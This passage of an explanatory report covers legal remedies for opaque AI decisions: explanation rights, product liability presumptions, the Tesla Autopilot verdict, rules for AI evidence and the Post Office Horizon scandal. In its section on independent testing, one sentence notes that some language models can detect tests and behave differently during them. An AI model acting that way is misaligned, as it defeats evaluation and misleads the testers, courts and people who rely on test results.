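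Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which AI only assists a person. It applies to listed "high-risk" uses, including recruitment and credit assessment. Someone who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could not refuse a request just because a loan officer had approved the system's recommendation.

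It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which will now apply to credit and recruitment systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its start date does not seem to have moved. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result.

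### Reasons for refusing a loan in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before modern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

The rule applies whether or not a person made the decision, but it requires little detail. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. This could mislead someone refused by the lender's eleven-parameter network. "Length of employment" would be a true reason, because more years in the job lowered her result, but she would almost certainly think she had not worked there long enough.

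The commentary also lets a lender choose its principal reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just qualified or with all applicants. The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first, as switching the comparison from Ruth to Omar did.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in guidance that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complicated for them to understand. A lender that cannot identify the reasons should therefore not use the model. In 2023, the bureau added that lenders may not pick the closest item from a standard list if it does not reflect the real reason. Both documents interpret existing law, so lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the bureau withdrew the guidance.

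### Explanations that reduce appeals

Explanations can affect how people feel about a decision as well as help them contest it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a ruling against them. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, gives these averages on scales from one to seven:

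| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The effects are fairly large, but the press release's headline, that people trust such rulings if they get an explanation, overstates them. The middle of the scale is four, so participants who got an explanation were only slightly confident in the process and still leaned towards appealing. People who had really lost a case might also react differently from people who imagined losing one.

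The researchers think explanations work largely because they make people feel the court respects them. In an earlier study, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), making an AI judge's rulings easier to interpret also narrowed the gap between the perceived fairness of AI and human judges.

The Dublin participants could not check the explanation they read. The ruling was imaginary and had no real causes to explain, but the explanation still increased their trust. The press release describes no comparison between true and false explanations. But if people cannot tell them apart, a plausible false one will probably increase trust about as much as a true one, at least until someone exposes it.

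The Houston court noted that fair procedures are meant to make people feel that the government has treated them fairly and to prevent mistakes. A false explanation can make people feel fairly treated while making mistakes harder to prevent. Metikoš and Van Domselaar warn that people who are not given a system's real reasoning may spend their effort disputing factors that barely mattered. The Dublin results suggest that some may not dispute the decision at all.

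Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and half of both the rightly and the wrongly refused appeal. The lender then starts sending plausible reasons that have nothing to do with its decisions, and the appeal rate falls to 30 per cent in both groups. Now 30 of the wrongly refused applicants appeal instead of 50. The lender has fewer complaints, but 20 more people accept a wrong decision.

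True explanations could also reduce appeals without doing this harm. An applicant who learns that the lender counted two missed payments against her will probably appeal if she has never missed one, but may not if she remembers missing both. So a fall in appeals does not show whether an explanation is good. Researchers could test explanations by giving people true or false ones for real decisions, including decisions known to be wrong, and measuring how often people appeal against the wrong decisions.

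CK had reason to doubt what Dun & Bradstreet sent her because it showed a very good score, which did not fit with a refusal. If the firm had sent her a low score and a plausible but false reason, she might never have gone to court. Regulators should therefore not rely on complaints to find false explanations. They could take a random sample of refusal letters and test any counterfactual explanations on the lender's model.

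## How courts deal with harm and evidence from AI systems

CK went to court to find out why a company had refused her. The victim of an accident involving an AI system usually wants compensation, and has to convince a court that something was wrong with the system. Courts also decide whether to accept the output of AI systems as evidence, for example when a prosecutor relies on a program that matched the defendant's face to a blurred photograph. In both situations, a judge may have to rule without anyone being able to explain how the system reached its output.

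### What a victim has to prove

In a civil case, the claimant, who is the person asking for compensation, normally has the burden of proof, so she loses if the evidence leaves the court undecided. In a claim based on fault, she has to prove that somebody was careless. Product liability law usually doesn't require this, but she must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

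Claimants can sometimes prove that a product was defective without explaining how it failed, because courts usually ask whether it was as safe as people have a right to expect. A delivery robot that drives into a cyclist waiting at a red light is plainly not safe enough, whatever happened inside its neural network.

A missed diagnosis is harder. Suppose software that reads scans misses a patient's tumour. Every reader misses some, so one miss does not show that the software is defective. But suppose tests find that it misses 20 per cent of tumours in patients with breast implants, where a sound product would miss 5 per cent. Of every 20 tumours it misses in such patients, a sound product would have caught at least 15. The chance that the flaw caused this patient's missed diagnosis is therefore at least

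(20 − 5) / 20 = 75%

If the software missed only 8 per cent of these tumours, the minimum would be 37.5 per cent. That would not be enough by itself in a court that asks whether the defect more likely than not caused the harm. The patient can make this argument without knowing why the network does worse on patients with implants. But she needs separate results for those patients, which the maker is much more likely to have.

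### Europe's presumptions against the maker

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, is meant to correct this imbalance. It counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The directive would not help the lender's applicant, because a refused loan is none of these.

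Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the evidence would otherwise be a file of a billion parameters.

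Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but lets her rely on presumptions. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as with the delivery robot. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

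The patient with the missed tumour may need a further presumption. If she shows that what she alleges is likely, but proving it remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The court can therefore find for the patient even if experts cannot explain how the system works.

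How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on what "likely" means. In Germany, a claimant normally has to convince the judge fully that her account is true, so having to show only that it is likely would be a real advantage. Irish courts already decide civil claims on whether they are more likely true than not, so the presumption would add little there if "likely" means the same thing.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It could, for example, present tests in which its software missed no more tumours in patients with implants than in others. The maker also escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when it put the product on the market or while the product was still under its control. This defence should fail if an ordinary test would have revealed the bad behaviour, even if the flaw was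 hidden in a large network, because people can discover a defect without explaining it. The defence would be stronger if the flaw appeared only in conditions that nobody could reasonably have thought to test.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which a text from the Council of the European Union describes as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A claim against a hospital for relying carelessly on an AI system, rather than against the system's maker, therefore still depends on national law.

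### A dropped phone in Key Largo

The best-known American verdict on a partly automated car did not depend on anyone explaining the car's neural network. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. He went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student standing beside it, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

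Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on where Tesla had not designed it to work, that it did too little to keep drivers attentive, and that the car should have braked for the Tahoe. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, but that the car let McGee do so. The car had also given him 23 "strikeouts" in three months for ignoring its warnings to pay attention, including one on that drive. A strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive.

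Jurors watched video from the car's cameras with labels showing that the system had identified the edge of the road, the painted stop line, the Tahoe and a pedestrian nearby (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025). In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said the car had not braked because the company had designed automatic braking in 2019 only for the rear of vehicles in the car's own lane. The software that detected the Tahoe was collecting data for future features and could not brake or steer. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

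How Tesla's networks worked was largely irrelevant because, as with the Uber and Cruise crashes, there was a readable record of what the system had detected. The jury had to judge decisions by Tesla's engineers, such as where to allow Autopilot and how long to lock out an inattentive driver. If the video had shown that the network missed the Tahoe, the two sides might have had to argue whether a better network was possible in 2019.

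The hardest question about causation was whether a longer lockout after a strikeout would have stopped McGee from crashing. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought it would have. Tesla called this speculation, arguing that nobody could know what such a reckless driver would have done. Judge Beth Bloom let the jury decide. Jurors also heard about Tesla's handling of the car's data after the crash, which the plaintiffs presented as a cover-up. But according to Tesla, Bloom had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

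In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of that $129 million was about $42.6 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought its total to about $243 million. Under the EU directive, the driver's share of the blame would not reduce what the maker owes the victims, but the maker might recover some of that money from the driver.

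Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that were not standard in the industry. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

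### The witness who pressed the button

In Benavides, Tesla challenged the plaintiffs' experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the judge to check that expert testimony is reliable before the jury hears it. The rule also applies to experts who rely on AI systems. Whoever calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, judges have often asked whether anyone has tested the method and how often it produces errors.

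But a party may offer the system's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such a witness. To close this gap, the committee that drafts evidence rules, chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

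The committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers systems that nobody can explain. Normally the party offering the output would have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. According to the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain the process, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown that it is reliable. But the party could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by presenting studies that show a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also consider whether those studies resemble the case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

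The draft would therefore accept Alex London's argument that good tests can replace an explanation, as long as the tests are relevant. A low error rate from an irrelevant test can easily mislead. Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. That sounds reliable enough if the police compare one suspect with one photograph. But if they search a database of a million people, the program will produce about 100 false matches, and the real culprit may not be in the database.

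### Why Rule 707 stalled

Rule 707 was not in force in late 2026 and may never take effect. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on experts cover complex computer analysis. That is true when an expert testifies, but the objection does not address Furman's example of the witness who pressed the button.

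Other critics, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that generally sides with business, argued that the rule would backfire by encouraging parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. They worried that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated evidence", was too broad, so the committee changed it to "artificial intelligence".

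In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment. It planned to consult technical experts in the autumn first, partly to find out whether anyone needs the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. By early November, officials were gradually moving toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Ontario's civil rules committee has gone further and drafted rules on AI-generated evidence, which it expected to release in November, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

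Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School suggests closing the gap instead by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, and using the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit (Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, but if a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, repeating it in court would generally be barred as hearsay. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

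### Inspecting a DNA program

Courts have more experience with ordinary software. Prosecutors in New Jersey accused Corey Pickett and another man of firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reports that DNA from two guns and a ski mask was not good enough for traditional analysis. Prosecutors had the samples analysed with TrueAllele, a program that linked Pickett to one gun and the mask.

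Programs like TrueAllele are useful when a sample contains a mixture of several people's DNA. They calculate a likelihood ratio:

chance of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of the data if an unrelated person did instead

If the first chance is two in 1,000 and the second is two in a million, the ratio is 1,000. This ratio depends on assumptions, such as how many people contributed and how to treat faint signals that might be noise. A mistake in how the program handles these assumptions could make weak evidence against a defendant look strong.

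Pickett's lawyers asked to examine TrueAllele's source code, the instructions its programmers had written. Its maker, Cybergenetics, considered the code a trade secret, and the trial judge refused the request. In February 2021, a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision and held that an independent expert could examine the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence, as Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) explains. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes the court's reasoning that "software is not immune from error" and that fairness requires access.

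Prosecutors see less value in reading code. In a later case about STRmix, a similar program, the State of New Jersey argued that the volume of testing on samples with known contributors was enough to show that the program was reliable. It also complained that most of the defence experts had never tried the program. Such tests are strong evidence if they include samples as difficult as the one in the case. Both methods are needed, though, because code review can find a mistake that affects only a rare kind of sample, which the tests may not have included.

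### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. From 1984, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. After that, a defendant who blamed the computer had to produce some evidence of a fault.

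That proved disastrous for sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of Britain's post offices. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, reported shortfalls in their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024.

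The presumption rests on the idea that computers rarely fail, but a low overall error rate does not mean that errors are rare among the cases that reach a court. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit an account every month, and the software reports a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts. It gets 99.99 per cent of accounts right but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes 36 real ones, a quarter of the people under suspicion are innocent.

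Along with the presumption, the Post Office's failure to disclose evidence of problems with Horizon contributed to the convictions, so defendants were told to prove a fault while the Post Office held the records. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

### What the code of a learned system would reveal

Programmers wrote the rules for Horizon and TrueAllele, so an expert with the code, enough time and the relevant data can find out what those rules are. The lender's neural network is a learned system, and an expert can find out much less about how such a system makes decisions from the code that runs it. For the lender's eleven-parameter network, that code would be a few lines that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero, and the same lines would run any other network of that shape.

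Reading the code could still be worthwhile. An expert might notice that the program counts missed payments over two years when the lender says it counts them over one. The separate code used in training could show which past loans the lender left out, or what kind of error it told the computer to reduce. But the expert could not tell from any of this code that the network penalises some applicants for years in the job, because training put that policy in the parameters.

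A court order for the source code alone would give a defence expert too little to test an AI system's decision. She would also need the parameters, the exact version of the model, its settings and the original input. She could then rerun the system with altered inputs to find out which changes affect the output.

### What each remedy can do

Logging is the easiest place to start, and the other remedies depend on it. The EU directive obliges a maker to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a company that keeps no records has little to disclose. A useful log only has to let an expert repeat the decision. It doesn't need to record every activation, which would explain nothing to a judge. For a loan, the inputs, the result and the version of the model might take up a kilobyte, so a million decisions would fit in a gigabyte. Video from a car takes far more space, though the car could save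 just the minute before a crash. Critics can also fairly object that logs invade privacy. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the 2026 amendment postponed this duty until at least December 2027.

Disclosure is most useful against secrecy, which was the main problem for the sub-postmasters and for Loomis. Companies object that disclosure exposes trade secrets to competitors. Courts can largely prevent this by letting an expert examine the material under a duty of confidence, and the EU directive expressly allows protective measures. The objection that disclosure favours people who can pay an expert is harder to answer, because a claimant who receives a billion parameters is no better off without the money to hire someone to run them.

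Independent testing would spare each claimant that expense, since one good study can serve many cases. The draft note to Rule 707 suggests asking whether outside evaluators can get research licences. Independent tests are useful even if the developer has tested the system thoroughly, because the developer chose its own tests and has an interest in passing them. A serious objection to independent testing is that general tests may not resemble the case before the court, or may have used a different version of the model. Some language models can also detect tests and may behave differently during them, which makes this problem worse. Testers can reduce these problems by replaying the logged input from the case on the same version of the model.

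When all this evidence still leaves the cause unclear, a presumption against the maker settles who bears the loss. Tesla's objection to the Benavides verdict applies here too, because a company that fears paying for accidents it did not cause may hold back features that save lives. The EU addresses this by requiring the claimant to show that a defect or causal link is likely and by letting the maker rebut the presumption. Some makers will still pay for harm they did not cause, but without the presumption, some victims would bear losses that a defect did cause, even though they had no say in whether to sell a system that nobody can explain.

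Excluding evidence protects people from unreliable output, especially in criminal trials, where a mistake can send someone to prison. But a strict rule could also keep out reliable evidence, including evidence that a defendant is innocent. The revised Rule 707 partly meets this objection by admitting unexplained output that has done well in relevant tests. Exclusion doesn't help an accident victim who has to prove a defect. If the court in Benavides had excluded the labelled video because nobody could explain how the network recognised a Tahoe, the plaintiffs would have lost some of their best evidence.
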